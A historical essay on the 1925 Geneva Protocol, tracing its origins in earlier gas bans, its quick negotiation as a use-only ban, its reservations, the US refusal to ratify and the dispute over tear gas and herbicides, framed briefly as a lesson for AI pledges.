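# The 1925 Geneva Protocol: a quick ban on using chemical and biological weapons, the slow bans on making them, and what this suggests for AI pledges

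## What is a ban on use only, and what rules on gas existed before 1925?

The Geneva Protocol is a one-page treaty of 17 June 1925 in which states promised not to use poison gas or bacteriological weapons in war. Diplomats agreed on it at a conference on the arms trade under the League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War had set up to keep the peace. In *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, Zanders (2025) counts 147 member states as of June 2025 and calls the treaty the League's only achievement in weapon control.

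The Protocol left its members free to make and store these weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 later banned making and storing them. Governments and companies now make narrow promises about artificial intelligence, and the century since 1925 can help us judge whether quick, narrow promises make fuller ones more likely or reduce the pressure for them.

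### Use, trade, production and possession

Large-scale chemical warfare began in 1915 with chlorine gas. A state that wants to use chlorine as a weapon has to make or buy it, put it into cylinders or shells, store them, and eventually release the gas at an enemy. A treaty can forbid any of these acts without forbidding the others.

A use ban forbids only the release of the weapons, so members may still make and stockpile them. A trade ban forbids sales across borders, which hurts states without a chemical industry but has little effect on states with one. A production ban prevents new weapons but leaves old stocks in place. A possession ban also covers existing stocks, so the treaty has to provide for their destruction. The later conventions ban both production and stockpiling. The Protocol is only a use ban. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Grunden and Tuovinen, 2025) notes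 that it did not deal with verification, manufacture, stockpiling or transfer.

Verification means checking that states keep a treaty, through inspections, declarations and other methods. A ban on use can work with little verification, because the enemy sees the weapon used and has every reason to complain. Production is harder to check because it happens inside factories and often involves dual use, meaning that the same substance, equipment or knowledge serves both peaceful and military ends. Chlorine, for example, bleaches cloth and disinfects water, so finding a tank of it doesn't prove that a state is making weapons.

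In 1920, when the League first took up the subject of gas, officials already disagreed about whether limiting its manufacture would help prevent its use. In Zanders's account, the French delegate René Viviani held that nobody could prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture, and that manufacture would be harder to stop for gas than for guns and ammunition. The League's military advisers took nearly the opposite view, that limits on peacetime production would not restrict use in war. Viviani's view implied that a use ban alone was worth little, and the advisers' view implied the same of a production ban. Either view suited a government that wanted to keep its gas, and the main powers of the First World War kept theirs.

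A state that has signed a treaty takes on its legal duties by ratifying it, and a state that did not sign can join by accession. A treaty enters into force on the date it begins to bind the states that have ratified it. A reservation is a statement a state makes on joining that limits what it accepts.

### The Hague Declaration of 1899

Rules against poison in war are much older than rules against gas. France and the Holy Roman Empire agreed in 1675 to ban poisoned bullets, and the United States Army's field manual of 1863 excluded poison from modern warfare. In 1899, a peace conference of twenty-six states at The Hague failed to limit armaments but wrote down the customs of war. The resulting convention banned poison and poisoned weapons in an article that the delegates passed without discussion.

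The delegates treated gas separately from poison, in Declaration (IV, 2), and argued over it at length. Zanders attributes the separation to a change in vocabulary during the nineteenth century. "Poison" had come to mean natural toxins and a rather primitive way of fighting, while "asphyxiating gases" were products of modern chemistry that nobody had yet tried as a weapon. The American naval delegate argued that gas might decide a future war without causing needless suffering, and the United States refused to sign. Britain then withheld its signature too, because without the United States there was no consensus.

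The promise was very narrow. In the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) text of *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, the parties agreed to abstain from using "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". This wording did not cover gas released by other means, and it arguably did not cover a shell that carried both gas and a serious explosive charge. The Declaration bound its parties only in wars among themselves, and it stopped binding them in a given war as soon as a state outside the agreement joined either side.

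Most of the powers that would fight in 1914 had accepted the declaration by then. The list of parties in the Dutch government's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles* shows that Germany, France, Belgium and Russia ratified it on 4 September 1900 and Britain acceded on 30 August 1907. The United States is not on the list.

On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops released chlorine from cylinders and let it drift over the Allied trenches. They fired no projectiles, so the attack arguably complied with the letter of the Declaration while defeating its purpose. The older rule against poison was not limited to projectiles, and one can reasonably read it as covering chlorine. But the delegates of 1899 had treated gas and poison separately, so a government's lawyers could argue that the rule did not cover gas. The wording soon mattered little. By 1918 field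 commanders had authority to fire poison gas shells as they saw fit, which the Declaration had plainly meant to prevent. Under its own terms, the Declaration had stopped applying by April 1917 at the latest, when the United States entered the war.

The medical article *Trauma-toxicology* estimates that armies used about 125,000 tons of chemical agent in the First World War, causing about 90,000 deaths and 1.3 million non-fatal casualties. By those figures, about one casualty in fifteen died. Official British statistics, which Zanders reproduces, give a lower death rate of 3.3 per cent (6,062 of 180,983 gassed soldiers). Both rates are uncertain because documents declassified much later showed that the official counts had left out whole categories of gas casualties.

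The low death rate from gas helped its defenders argue in the 1920s and 1930s that it was humane, because it put soldiers out of action mostly without killing them. One American magazine article of 1935 claimed that 24 per cent of US soldiers wounded by bullets or shrapnel had died, against two per cent of those hurt by gas. Opponents pointed to the suffering of individual victims and to the way gas clouds drift beyond the battlefield. Writers on air power were by then proposing to drop gas from aircraft, and fear of gas attacks on cities greatly strengthened the opponents' case. Disgust at gas after 1918 was still less universal than is commonly supposed. Zanders argues that many soldiers had come to regard it as one nuisance among many.

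### Versailles, 1919: a production ban for the losers

The first ban on making gas came from the peace treaty with Germany, signed at Versailles on 28 June 1919. Article 171 treated the use of "asphyxiating, poisonous and other gases" as already prohibited and therefore forbade Germany to make or import them, or materials specially intended for making, storing or using them. Article 172 gave Germany three months to tell the main Allied governments how it had made the toxic substances it used in the war or had prepared for use. Zanders regards the two articles as the first legal provisions to ban possessing, making or importing chemical weapons without qualification. He also traces to them the compulsory declaration of past weapons work, which became a standard tool of later disarmament.

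The Allies did not apply any of this to themselves, and their motives were not purely military. German firms had a near-monopoly on the world's dyestuffs and pharmaceuticals, and the industry's spare capacity had let Germany test and produce new gases without much harm to the rest of its war effort. In April 1919 Britain proposed that Germany hand over every chemical process behind its wartime gases, with plant drawings, manufacturing instructions and research reports. President Woodrow Wilson opposed the plan because he suspected that the Europeans wanted commercial secrets. Britain then proposed a version that was worded in terms of disarmament and gave the Allies a right to inspect all the plants concerned.

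The negotiators dropped the inspection right from Article 172 before the treaty was final. France, for one, seriously doubted that anyone could verify or enforce arms reductions. Other articles of the treaty sent Allied control commissions into Germany to supervise its disarmament, but in Zanders's judgement, the Allies could never be certain that they had learned all of Germany's methods. This precedent matters for the later bans because the Allies had unusually favourable conditions, as victors dictating terms to a single defeated country.

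The Versailles section on German disarmament stated that its purpose was to make possible "a general limitation of the armaments of all nations". Within a few years, many League delegates had come to regard the ban on gas as applying to other members too, which the treaty's drafters probably did not intend. The great powers found it awkward to defend a rule for Germany alone.

### Washington, 1922: a use ban that never took effect

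The United States stayed out of the League, but in November 1921 it called a conference in Washington on naval armaments. The United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan took part in the arms talks. On 6 January 1922, a small subcommittee of their experts recommended that states be free to use gas against enemy forces on land and at sea, and that only attacks on cities and other large groups of non-combatants be prohibited.

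Most of the subcommittee's reasons came up again in later decades. It argued that gas was so powerful against an unprepared army that no country would dare rely on an agreement an unscrupulous enemy might break. It also thought that nobody could restrict research, and that limiting the manufacture of several war gases was impractical because they had large and growing peacetime uses. The experts doubted that a ban on use would be easy to police either. They pointed out that high explosives give off gases with similar effects, so each side would find gassed men after the first battle and could use this as an excuse to begin chemical warfare in earnest.

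The American delegation overruled the experts, including its own. Its advisory committee, which the president had chosen to represent prominent organisations and link the conference with the public, called for the abolition of chemical warfare as "abhorrent to civilization". Elihu Root, a former secretary of state, turned this opinion into a draft resolution, citing Article 171 of the Versailles treaty and the Hague rules as authority. The other four powers agreed the next day, and with small changes the text became Article V of a treaty signed on 6 February 1922. It prohibited the use in war of every kind of poison gas and "all analogous liquids, materials, or devices". The ban had no projectile loophole, but it did not cover production or possession.

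Root granted that states under the stress of war would break even their most solemn promises, but he thought public opinion could punish a violator as severely as any criminal statute. He also thought public opinion worked best when the rule was simple, since people get confused when the facts are complicated and disputed. This supports banning use rather than production, because newspaper readers can tell for themselves whether a country has broken the rule "Do not use gas", but not whether it has broken a limit on the output of dye works.

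The treaty failed because France objected to its submarine clauses and never ratified it. The conference had managed to restrict only two new methods of warfare, gas and the use of submarines against merchant ships, and it put both in one document. The other four powers ratified it. UK Parliament's *Treaty concerning the Protection of neutrals and non-combatants in naval warfare* records the British Empire's ratification on 4 August 1922 and leaves the date of entry into force blank. The American government files the text as *Unperfected Treaty No. R–6* (1922). Washington had promised to invite all other states to join once the treaty took effect, so League members waited for an invitation, but none came.

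A similar rule did take effect in Central America. Costa Rica, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras and Nicaragua signed an arms convention in February 1923 with an article against the use of gas, and it entered into force on 24 November 1924. In early 1925, several treaties described the use of gas as already prohibited, but no general treaty in force clearly prohibited it. The delegates at Geneva took the wording of Article V, left out the rules on submarines, and added bacteriological weapons.

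### How long the fuller bans took

Counted from the signing of the Protocol on 17 June 1925, the later steps came at these distances:

| Date | Step | Time since 17 June 1925 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February 1928 | General entry into force of the Protocol | 2 years 7 months |
| 10 April 1972 | BWC opened for signature | 46 years 9 months |
| 26 March 1975 | BWC in force | 49 years 9 months |
| 13 January 1993 | CWC opened for signature | 67 years 6 months |
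| 29 April 1997 | CWC in force | 71 years 10 months |
| July 2023 | Last declared chemical stockpile destroyed | 98 years |

The first date is a formal one, because the Protocol bound each state from the day that state deposited its ratification. Zanders gives 27 April 1997 for the CWC's entry into force, two days before the usual date, but the difference does not matter here.

The gap between the use ban and the full ban on chemical weapons was about seventy years, as people often say. It was 67 and a half years from signature to signature, 69 from entry into force to entry into force, and nearly 72 from the signing of the Protocol to the day the CWC took effect. The gap was shorter for biological weapons, at about 47 years from signature to signature. The seventy-year figure also leaves out the destruction of existing stocks, which took another 26 years after the CWC entered into force.

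## How was the Protocol agreed in six weeks?

The conference that produced the Protocol met to regulate the arms trade, and its draft treaty did not mention gas. The victors of the First World War had signed an arms trade convention at Saint-Germain-en-Laye in 1919, but the United States announced in July 1922 that it could not ratify the convention, which never took effect. The League began work on a replacement in 1923. Eager for the Americans to take part, it told the drafters to avoid any clause that might make American ratification difficult. The conference opened in Geneva on 4 May 1925 with forty-four delegations, including one from Germany. The Soviet Union declined its invitation, and its absence worried its neighbours throughout the talks.

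Most of the work took place in a General Committee, which went through the draft article by article and sent difficult points to a Legal Committee or a Military Committee. Zanders has traced the discussion of gas through the minutes of all three committees, almost day by day.

### The American proposal and the lawyers' doubt

On 7 May Theodore Burton, the congressman who led the American delegation, asked the General Committee to add a ban on exporting poison gas. His draft opened with the condemnation of gas from Article V of the 1922 Washington treaty, but it required states only to stop exporting gases "intended or designed for use in connection with operations of war". The next day he submitted an alternative version that added penalties for breaking the ban.

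Burton pointed out two difficulties himself. Somebody would have to distinguish war gases from industrial gases, and countries that made gas could keep supplying themselves while other countries lost access to it. He offered no solution to either and suggested that committees study them.

General Kazimierz Sosnkowski of Poland immediately asked the conference to apply whatever it decided about chemical weapons to bacteriological weapons too. Hungary wanted an exemption for equipment that protects people against gas. Its peace treaty forbade it to have chemical weapons, so it could legally acquire only the protective equipment.

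The proposals went first to the Legal Committee, which had no other work yet. It had to establish whether international law already prohibited the use of gas. This mattered for a trade treaty because the draft convention let governments license arms exports only where the weapon's "use is not prohibited by international law". If gas was already illegal, the convention would cover it with little extra drafting, but otherwise the conference would be banning trade in a lawful weapon.

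The lawyers could not agree. Zoltán Baranyai of Hungary argued that Article 171 of the Versailles treaty prohibited gas for all parties to that treaty, not just Germany. Titus Komarnicki, the Polish delegation's legal adviser, regarded the Washington treaty as a moral condemnation and an attempt to turn that condemnation into law. Allen Dulles, speaking for the United States, wanted to keep to the arms trade, because delegates would need new instructions from their governments for anything broader. On 20 May the committee handed the question back with options ranging from an article against exports to a declaration that using gas was illegal. Zanders reads this as an admission that no universal ban on use was in force.

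### Why the delegates rejected a trade ban

The General Committee asked the Military Committee to look only at the export ban and the Hungarian exemption. On 23 May the Americans gave it a simpler text that left out the condemnation of use and covered only gases "exclusively designed or intended" for war. The word "exclusively" would have exempted most of the gases that mattered. For example, an exporter could have shipped chlorine to a foreign army and accurately described it as an industrial chemical.

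The committee's rapporteur, General Alberto de Marinis of Italy, had sat on a small League committee that consulted chemists and bacteriologists in 1923 and 1924, and he used their answers in his report. Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) reproduces much of it. André Mayer of the Collège de France had written that most of the substances were common materials, and that making them differed little from making medicines. Joaquin Zanetti of Columbia University had warned that chemical factories could switch to war production "almost overnight". De Marinis added that farmers now used some products first made purely for the war.

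The conference had handled a similar problem with guns by drawing up lists that separated hunting weapons from military ones. A list did not work for chemicals because the same compound could have both civilian and military uses, and chemists kept discovering new compounds. Colonel Réquin of France thought a treaty could at most ban the export of certain shells already filled with gas.

The other objection was that an export ban would hurt only the countries without a chemical industry, as Burton had foreseen. The Turkish delegate, Colonel Mehmed Tevfik, argued that if some states prepared in peacetime to use gas, others would have to import it, and that a state attacked with gas should be free to reply with it. Small countries that could no longer import gas would have had to build their own plants, so the ban might have increased the number of producers.

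Delegates defended the right of more countries to obtain gas because European governments of the 1920s feared a monopoly in chemical weapons more than their spread, as Arms Control Law explains. Several of them thought that selling the technology to weaker states would improve their own security.

The obvious remedy for the inequality was to stop everyone from making gas, and Admiral de Souza e Silva of Brazil called for a further convention on arms manufacture. But the dual-use problem made production as hard to control as trade. A ban on use avoided that problem, but it made countries equal only in law, because the producers would keep their factories and stocks.

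De Marinis considered a ban on use far more important than a ban on trade. Almost all of the committee agreed that a trade ban had little or no value without a ban on use. Colonel Lowe, for the British Empire, said that merely stopping exports would not prevent the use of gas.

### The special conference that never met

The Military Committee agreed that the important thing was a ban on use, but it declined to write one because, its members said, they had no instructions from their governments to do so. Poland proposed leaving the matter to a League conference on arms manufacture that was already being planned. Britain and Italy preferred a special conference, partly because de Marinis thought the Soviet Union might attend one.

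On 26 May Hugh Gibson of the United States proposed a new text that combined the Washington ban on use with a ban on exports and imports. Switzerland complained that leaving the matter to a later conference meant no progress now. Both countries went along with the majority but reserved the right to raise the matter again. The next day the committee unanimously adopted its report, which rejected the trade ban and recommended holding a special conference of all states soon.

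This outcome would have taken the subject out of American hands. Secretary of State Frank Kellogg suggested a fairly weak response in a telegram of 3 June, *The Secretary of State to the Chairman of the American Delegation (Burton)*. Burton could propose a resolution expressing the hope that states would try to prohibit gas exports, and remind the conference that other countries might join Article V of the Washington treaty. Kellogg suspected this would not be enough. He thought it "very important to keep initiative of this matter in our hands" and promised to ask President Calvin Coolidge about calling his own conference.

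The General Committee took up the report on 5 June. Colonel Lohner of Switzerland spoke before de Marinis could present it. Lohner argued that most of the states present had already accepted some rule against gas or poison, so the conference could recognise the prohibition as binding law straight away. His text left the detailed rules to a later universal convention.

Burton then questioned the need for another conference. Representatives of more than forty states were already in Geneva and could write an agreement based on Article V, leaving it open for other states to sign. If they could not, he said, Coolidge was ready to call a conference himself.

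Newspapers reported this as an ultimatum. According to *Arms Conference* (1925), a cable printed in New Zealand's Hawera Star, the United States would invite the whole world to Washington unless the delegates drew up a protocol immediately. The threat was believable, since the U.S. State Department's *Proposals for the calling by the President of the United States* records that Kellogg, then ambassador in London, discussed a possible disarmament conference with the British foreign secretary in February 1925. A Washington conference would also have moved the subject outside the League, as had happened in 1921.

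The threat's effect is hard to judge. Japan had already said it preferred the Swiss proposal before Burton spoke, and almost every speaker supported the Swiss and the Americans. Many delegates also felt they could hardly go home without condemning gas after discussing it in front of the world's press. Norway repeated its view that the League should abolish war, not regulate it, but promised not to obstruct. France expressed similar doubts and asked for guarantees of collective security. The committee adopted Burton's proposal that day and sent it to a drafting committee.

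The conference minutes show that Burton proposed the Protocol, though some accounts credit France. The Otago Daily Times' *Chemical Warfare* (1925) also reported that he had prompted the conference to act. The confusion may come from France's role as depositary, the government that keeps the treaty and receives ratifications. Zanders explains that France already had this role under the failed convention of 1919. Many people in Geneva also thought that giving the role to the League instead might upset the US Senate.

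### How bacteriological weapons got back in

The draft that the General Committee received on 8 June dealt only with gas. Sosnkowski politely suggested that the omission of bacteriological weapons was a misunderstanding. In a long speech, he said that these weapons were easier and cheaper to produce than gas, and that a country could make them in complete secrecy. He warned that one agent carrying a small container of microbes could start an epidemic far behind the front, and that no army could confine the disease to enemy soldiers.

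Burton replied that his instructions did not cover the subject but that he had the authority to accept the amendment on the spot, and nobody objected.

Historians have long wondered why Poland cared so much about bacteriological weapons. Poland had more than 400,000 cases of typhus between 1916 and 1923, and influenza killed Sosnkowski's ten-year-old daughter in 1918. During the war the Romanian government found anthrax and glanders cultures in the German legation in Bucharest and publicised the discovery. In 1924 Polish newspapers carried stories about Soviet germ bombs, which may have been false. Sosnkowski mentioned none of this at Geneva. A telegram of 9 June from Warsaw authorised him to sign a protocol on gas but did not mention bacteriological warfare, so the idea of banning it may have been largely his own. Zanders thinks the main motive was probably fear that the Soviet Union might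 acquire such weapons while staying outside every treaty. The historian Andrzej Krajewski has suggested that Polish intelligence about Soviet experiments won over the Americans, but the content of any such intelligence remains unknown.

In 1924 the League's experts doubted that germs would survive being fired in a shell, and they could not see how an army would control an epidemic once it had started. But they warned that future science might produce a formidable weapon. The clause on bacteriological weapons therefore asked governments to give up something that few soldiers then expected to use, which helps to explain why it passed without a debate.

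The General Committee unanimously approved the final text on 10 June. In five weeks a proposal to ban exports had become a ban on use:

| Text | Use of gas | Trade in gas | Bacteriological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| US draft, 7 May | Condemned in the opening words | Exports banned | Not covered |
| US draft, 23 May | Not mentioned | Exports banned if exclusively for war | Not covered |
| US draft, 26 May | Banned | Exports and imports banned | Not covered |
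| Draft protocol, 8 June | Banned | Not covered | Not covered |
| Final text, 10 June | Banned | Not covered | Use banned |

### How quick was it, and what did the delegates leave out?

The delegates agreed on a text five days after Burton's proposal, and the whole conference lasted just over six weeks. But the Protocol came about six years and seven months after the Armistice of November 1918, which is slow for a ban on a weapon that the public supposedly abhorred.

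The five days are also a little misleading, because the delegates took the ban's central wording from the Washington treaty, which five powers had already signed. Governments that disliked the idea of the League writing new laws of war could tell themselves that this law already existed. The drafters made one important change, so that no single state could block the Protocol the way France had blocked the Washington treaty.

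The lack of instructions had seemed decisive in late May, but twenty-six delegations had the authority to sign before the conference closed on 17 June, and twelve more states signed later.

The delegates agreed quickly mainly because the text avoided everything that had caused trouble in May. They dropped the clause on exports and imports. Production and stockpiling were outside the conference's mandate, and the delegates left them to future League conferences. France had asked the Military Committee to define, if possible, which chemicals had only peaceful uses and which could also serve in war. The committee failed to find a dividing line, and the Protocol uses the general wording of 1922 without definitions.

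The Protocol also had no provisions for verification and set up no body to investigate alleged gas attacks. The penalties in Burton's draft of 8 May would have applied only to illegal exports, and they were dropped along with the export ban. Nothing replaced them, so the Protocol does not specify how members should respond to a state that breaks its promise. Hungary had withdrawn its proposals on gas protection after critics objected that rules on defence would imply that gas warfare was going to continue.

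Many of those present saw the result as provisional. According to Zanders, they called it a protocol and not a treaty because they expected a general disarmament conference to return to the subject. The special conference they had abandoned might not have achieved more, since it would have faced the same dual-use problem.

The conference had been called to agree the arms traffic convention, which was signed on the same day but never entered into force. U.S. State Department papers show that in 1935 the Senate was still reconsidering a reservation it had attached to its consent. Sosnkowski had told the closing session on 17 June that the conference had approached disarmament from the wrong end, by trying to control the trade in arms without discussing their manufacture. He said that in future governments should settle questions of security first.

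## What did the states that joined actually promise?

The ban is one long sentence, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases*. Its opening clauses state that the "civilized world" has condemned the use of gas in war and that most powers have already banned it by treaty. The states that joined then "accept this prohibition", extend it to germ warfare, and "agree to be bound as between themselves" by the declaration.

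The rest of the Protocol is mostly procedure. Members promise to try to persuade other states to join, and the French and English texts have equal authority. There is no clause on how to leave. The ban covers only use "in war", which *Geneva Protocol*, a treaty guide from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), interprets as excluding civil wars.

### A set of mutual contracts

The words "as between themselves" were already in the draft that Hugh Gibson put to the Military Committee in May 1925. Zanders concludes from them that the Protocol works like a contract, so a member attacked with gas by another member may reply with gas. Zanders also concludes that members made their promises only to each other, not to states that stayed out, colonies that nobody recognised as states, or insurgent groups.

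By contrast, members of the later conventions, the BWC and the CWC, promise "never under any circumstances" to do what those treaties forbid, so one member's duty doesn't depend on what another state does.

Because the Protocol bound each state from the day of its own ratification, it needed no minimum number of members. France deposited its ratification first, on 10 May 1926, but no other state was bound until Liberia, which had not signed, joined in June 1927. Venezuela became the second signatory to ratify on 8 February 1928, which is probably why most sources date the Protocol's entry into force from that day. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases* uses the 1926 date of France's ratification.

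The set of mutual promises then grew as each state joined. Italy and the Soviet Union joined in April 1928, Germany in April 1929 and Britain on 9 April 1930. Until Britain joined, it and Germany owed each other nothing under the Protocol, though both had signed it. El Salvador signed on the first day but did not ratify until January 2010.

The Dutch Treaty Database lists 147 current members, including Honduras, which joined in 2025, and Andorra, which joined on 28 April 2026. If each pair of members counts as one contract, there are 10,731 contracts. Published totals vary by one, apparently because some include Yugoslavia, which ratified in 1929 and no longer exists.

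The Protocol's wording did not settle whether a member could reply in kind. In *Legal Aspects of the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, Baxter and Buergenthal (1970) looked to the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which they considered a highly authoritative guide even though it was not retroactive. Under its Article 60, a state specially affected by another member's serious breach may suspend the treaty towards that member. But the article exempts rules in humanitarian treaties that protect people, especially bans on reprisals, and a lawyer could argue that this exemption covers the Protocol. A state that wanted to be sure of its right to retaliate therefore had reason to put that right in writing when it joined.

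### The two standard reservations

France attached two reservations when it ratified the Protocol in 1926, and the Soviet Union and Britain did the same in 1928 and 1930. The first reservation meant that the Protocol bound the state only towards other members. The second freed the state from its promise to an enemy if that enemy's forces, or those of any of its allies, broke the ban.

An older summary on NTI's website lists about thirty states with both reservations, many of them former British dominions and colonies. Czechoslovakia and Mongolia made only the second. Germany, Switzerland and Mexico joined without any. A few Arab states added that joining did not mean they recognised Israel, and this was Syria's only reservation.

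The first reservation added little, because the phrase "as between themselves" already had much the same effect. The second added more, by making the right to retaliate indisputable and a country answerable for its allies' actions. It also released the state from the whole Protocol, not just the ban on gas, so a country that suffered a gas attack could lawfully have replied with germs.

Together with the contractual wording, these reservations turned the Protocol into what NTI calls a no-first-use agreement. The Protocol set up no body to investigate violations, so each government had to decide for itself whether an enemy had broken the rule. The experts at Washington had warned in 1922 that fumes from ordinary explosives could give either side an excuse to start using gas. A government that mistook such fumes for a gas attack could have believed that its reservation had released it from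 its promise.

The Protocol was still stronger than the Hague Declaration of 1899 in one respect. The Declaration stopped binding its members in a war as soon as an outsider joined either side. Under the Protocol, members remained bound to each other when an outsider entered the war, as long as the outsider did not use gas.

### An example with three states

By the end of 1941, Britain had joined the Protocol with both reservations and Germany with none, while Japan, Germany's ally, had signed but not ratified it. Suppose Japan had then used gas against British troops. The table shows who could lawfully have used gas against whom under the Protocol alone.

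| Use of gas by | Before a Japanese gas attack | After a Japanese gas attack on British troops |
|---|---|---|
| Britain against Germany | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Britain against Japan | Lawful | Lawful |
| Germany against Britain | Unlawful | Unlawful, unless Britain uses gas on Germany first |
| Japan against Britain | Lawful | Lawful |

Before the attack, the only promises in force are between Britain and Germany. Britain and Japan have promised each other nothing, so either could start gas warfare against the other without breaking the Protocol.

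The attack releases Britain from its promise to Germany. Germany has used no gas, but its ally Japan has, and that is enough under the second reservation. It doesn't matter that Japan had no duty under the Protocol to refrain, because the reservation depends on what the ally's forces do. Without its reservations, Britain would still be bound towards Germany, which has not broken the Protocol.

Germany's position is less certain. Under Article 21 of the Vienna Convention, a reservation applies to both sides, so Germany could have relied on Britain's conditions in its dealings with Britain. If Britain had replied with gas against Japan alone, Germany would still have been bound, because Britain owed Japan nothing under the Protocol and so would not have broken it. If Britain had then used gas against Germany, Germany could probably have used gas in return, since it would be odd to hold Germany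 to a promise from which Britain had released itself.

In this example, one attack by a country outside the Protocol could have made the use of gas lawful among all three countries, even though both members had kept their promises.

### Retaliation with gas but not with germs

The Netherlands attached a narrower reservation in 1930. It kept the right to retaliate with chemical weapons against an enemy that broke the rules, or whose allies did, but it gave up biological weapons completely in any war with another member. The United States copied this approach when it joined in 1975.

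The difference would have mattered most if an enemy had used germs first, because a state with the standard reservation could then have replied with either type of weapon, while the Netherlands could have replied only with gas. The Dutch position went further than the Protocol required and shows that a government could treat the two weapons separately long before each had its own treaty.

### Why the United States stayed out

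The United States had proposed the Protocol but took almost fifty years to join it. President Coolidge sent the text to the Senate on 12 January 1926. He had reason to expect an easy vote, because when the Senate approved the Washington treaty in 1922, no senator voted against it, and its wording on gas was nearly the same. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee supported the Protocol.

The opposition came from the Army's Chemical Warfare Service, which had run the American gas programme since 1918, and from the chemical industry. The American Chemical Society, the chemists' professional body, passed a resolution against the Protocol on 3 August 1925, less than seven weeks after the signing. Meselson's *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925* also describes a large lobby that opponents founded to prevent ratification, the National Association for Chemical Defense. Veterans' organisations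 and military officers supplied letters for opponents to use in the debate. The supporters had no comparable organisation.

The opponents relied mainly on the familiar argument that wartime casualty figures showed gas was humane. James Wadsworth, who chaired the Senate's military committee, could not see why anyone would abolish gas when it was "the least cruel of any in the last war". In Meselson's view, the supporters could have seriously challenged the accuracy and relevance of these figures, but they seemed unprepared to do so.

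The strongest reply came in a letter from General John Pershing, who had commanded the American army in France. He argued that allowing any gas would open the way to the deadliest ones, and possibly to the poisoning of whole populations. His argument did not depend on the casualty figures, which covered only the gases and targets of the last war. The senators on his side were more cautious. They mostly corrected misreadings of the text and promised that ratification would not weaken American preparations for gas warfare in case an enemy used it first. In effect, they were recommending a no-first-use pledge that would let the Chemical Warfare Service continue those preparations.

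A Senate exchange between William Borah, who was managing the Protocol there, and a Senator Reed later became important in the dispute over tear gas. Borah assured Reed that the Protocol did not affect police use of tear gas. Reed replied that it did outlaw tear gas in an international war. He asked whether, in a war with "some Central American country", it would be more merciful to disable enemy soldiers temporarily than to "blow them all over their cactus plants". Borah answered that soldiers put to sleep would be ready to fight again the next day unless someone captured them.

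The opposition surprised Borah, and on 13 December 1926 he had the Protocol sent back to his committee without a vote. It stayed there until President Harry Truman withdrew it in 1947 along with other old treaties.

Several things may explain why the Senate accepted the ban in 1922 but not in 1926. The Senate voted on the Washington treaty within two months of its signing, whereas opponents of the Protocol had eighteen months to organise. The older summary on NTI's website suggests that having a senator in the Washington delegation also helped. In 1952 an American diplomat, Benjamin Cohen, blamed the country's retreat into isolationism and its fear of treaties connected with the League. That fear probably contributed, but the arguments Meselson reports from the open debate are mostly about gas. The Senate also debated the Protocol in a secret session, which seems to have no official record.

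American policy moved further from the Protocol after the Second World War. In 1952 the Soviet Union asked the Security Council to call on all UN members to ratify it. Only the Soviet Union voted in favor, and the other ten members abstained. At the time, the United States was unwilling to ban the use of any weapons of mass destruction unless a disarmament agreement with effective safeguards could eliminate them. In 1925 the American delegation had proposed a ban on use without any safeguards.

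The U.S. Army's 1956 field manual stated that the United States was not party to any treaty in force that restricted gas or bacteriological warfare. In 1959 a House resolution proposed reaffirming that the country would never use these weapons first, as President Franklin Roosevelt had promised during World War II. The State and Defense Departments opposed it. The Defense Department wrote in March 1960 that similar declarations might apply equally to every other kind of weapon, and that it saw no reason to single out chemical and biological ones.

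### The dispute over tear gas and herbicides

In Vietnam, American forces widely used a powerful tear gas called CS and sprayed herbicides to destroy forest cover and food crops. At the UN in 1966, Hungary accused the United States of violating the Protocol and other international law. The American government replied that the Protocol did not cover nontoxic gases or herbicides. After the United States and its allies amended the draft resolution, the General Assembly called on all states to observe the Protocol's "principles and objectives" without settling what the Protocol covered.

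The difference between the two official texts was part of the problem. The English version bans "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases", which seems to cover every gas. The French version, in ICRC's *Protocole concernant la prohibition d'emploi à la guerre de gaz asphyxiants, toxiques* (1925), has "ou similaires" ("or similar") instead of "or other". On a narrow reading, the tear gas CS was not similar to poison gas because it seldom killed anyone.

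Baxter and Buergenthal reject this argument, noting that the French phrase "gaz toxiques" covers every chemical weapon that works through its toxic effect on living things, including tear gas. The history also supports the broad reading. In the 1926 debate, Reed objected to the Protocol because it would ban tear gas in war. In 1930, during preparations for a general disarmament conference, Britain and France held that the Protocol covered tear gas, and Italy, Spain and the Soviet Union supported them.

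The case against herbicides was harder to prove than the case against tear gas because the delegates of 1925 had not discussed chemical attacks on plants. Baxter and Buergenthal trace this to a League report of 1924, whose experts believed that only biological agents could be used against plants. It is hard to show that the delegates meant either to permit or to ban a weapon that their advisers thought impossible.

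There were also practical arguments about where to draw the line. Alva Myrdal, the Swedish disarmament ambassador, warned that allowing non-lethal chemicals in war could lead to escalation. She thought police use of tear gas and farmers' use of herbicides were separate questions. The American side could answer that tear gas sometimes saves lives, for instance when enemy soldiers hide among civilians. The older summary on NTI's website takes no position on the merits but notes that soldiers in Vietnam used tear gas and herbicides alongside other weapons. Tear gas could therefore contribute to deaths by driving people into the path of bullets or bombs.

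On 16 December 1969 the General Assembly adopted the broad reading in resolution 2603 A. It declared that international law, as embodied in the Protocol, prohibited the use in war of biological agents and of chemical agents employed for their "direct toxic effects on man, animals or plants". Eighty states voted in favour. Australia, Portugal and the United States voted against, and 36 states abstained, including Britain and France.

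The vote is weaker evidence than it looks, because General Assembly resolutions do not normally bind states and most NATO members opposed this one or abstained. But France and many other abstainers accepted the broad reading and had other objections to the resolution. The British disarmament minister, Fred Mulley, had argued that only members of the Protocol could decide what it meant. That would rule out the General Assembly, but also the United States, which was not a member.

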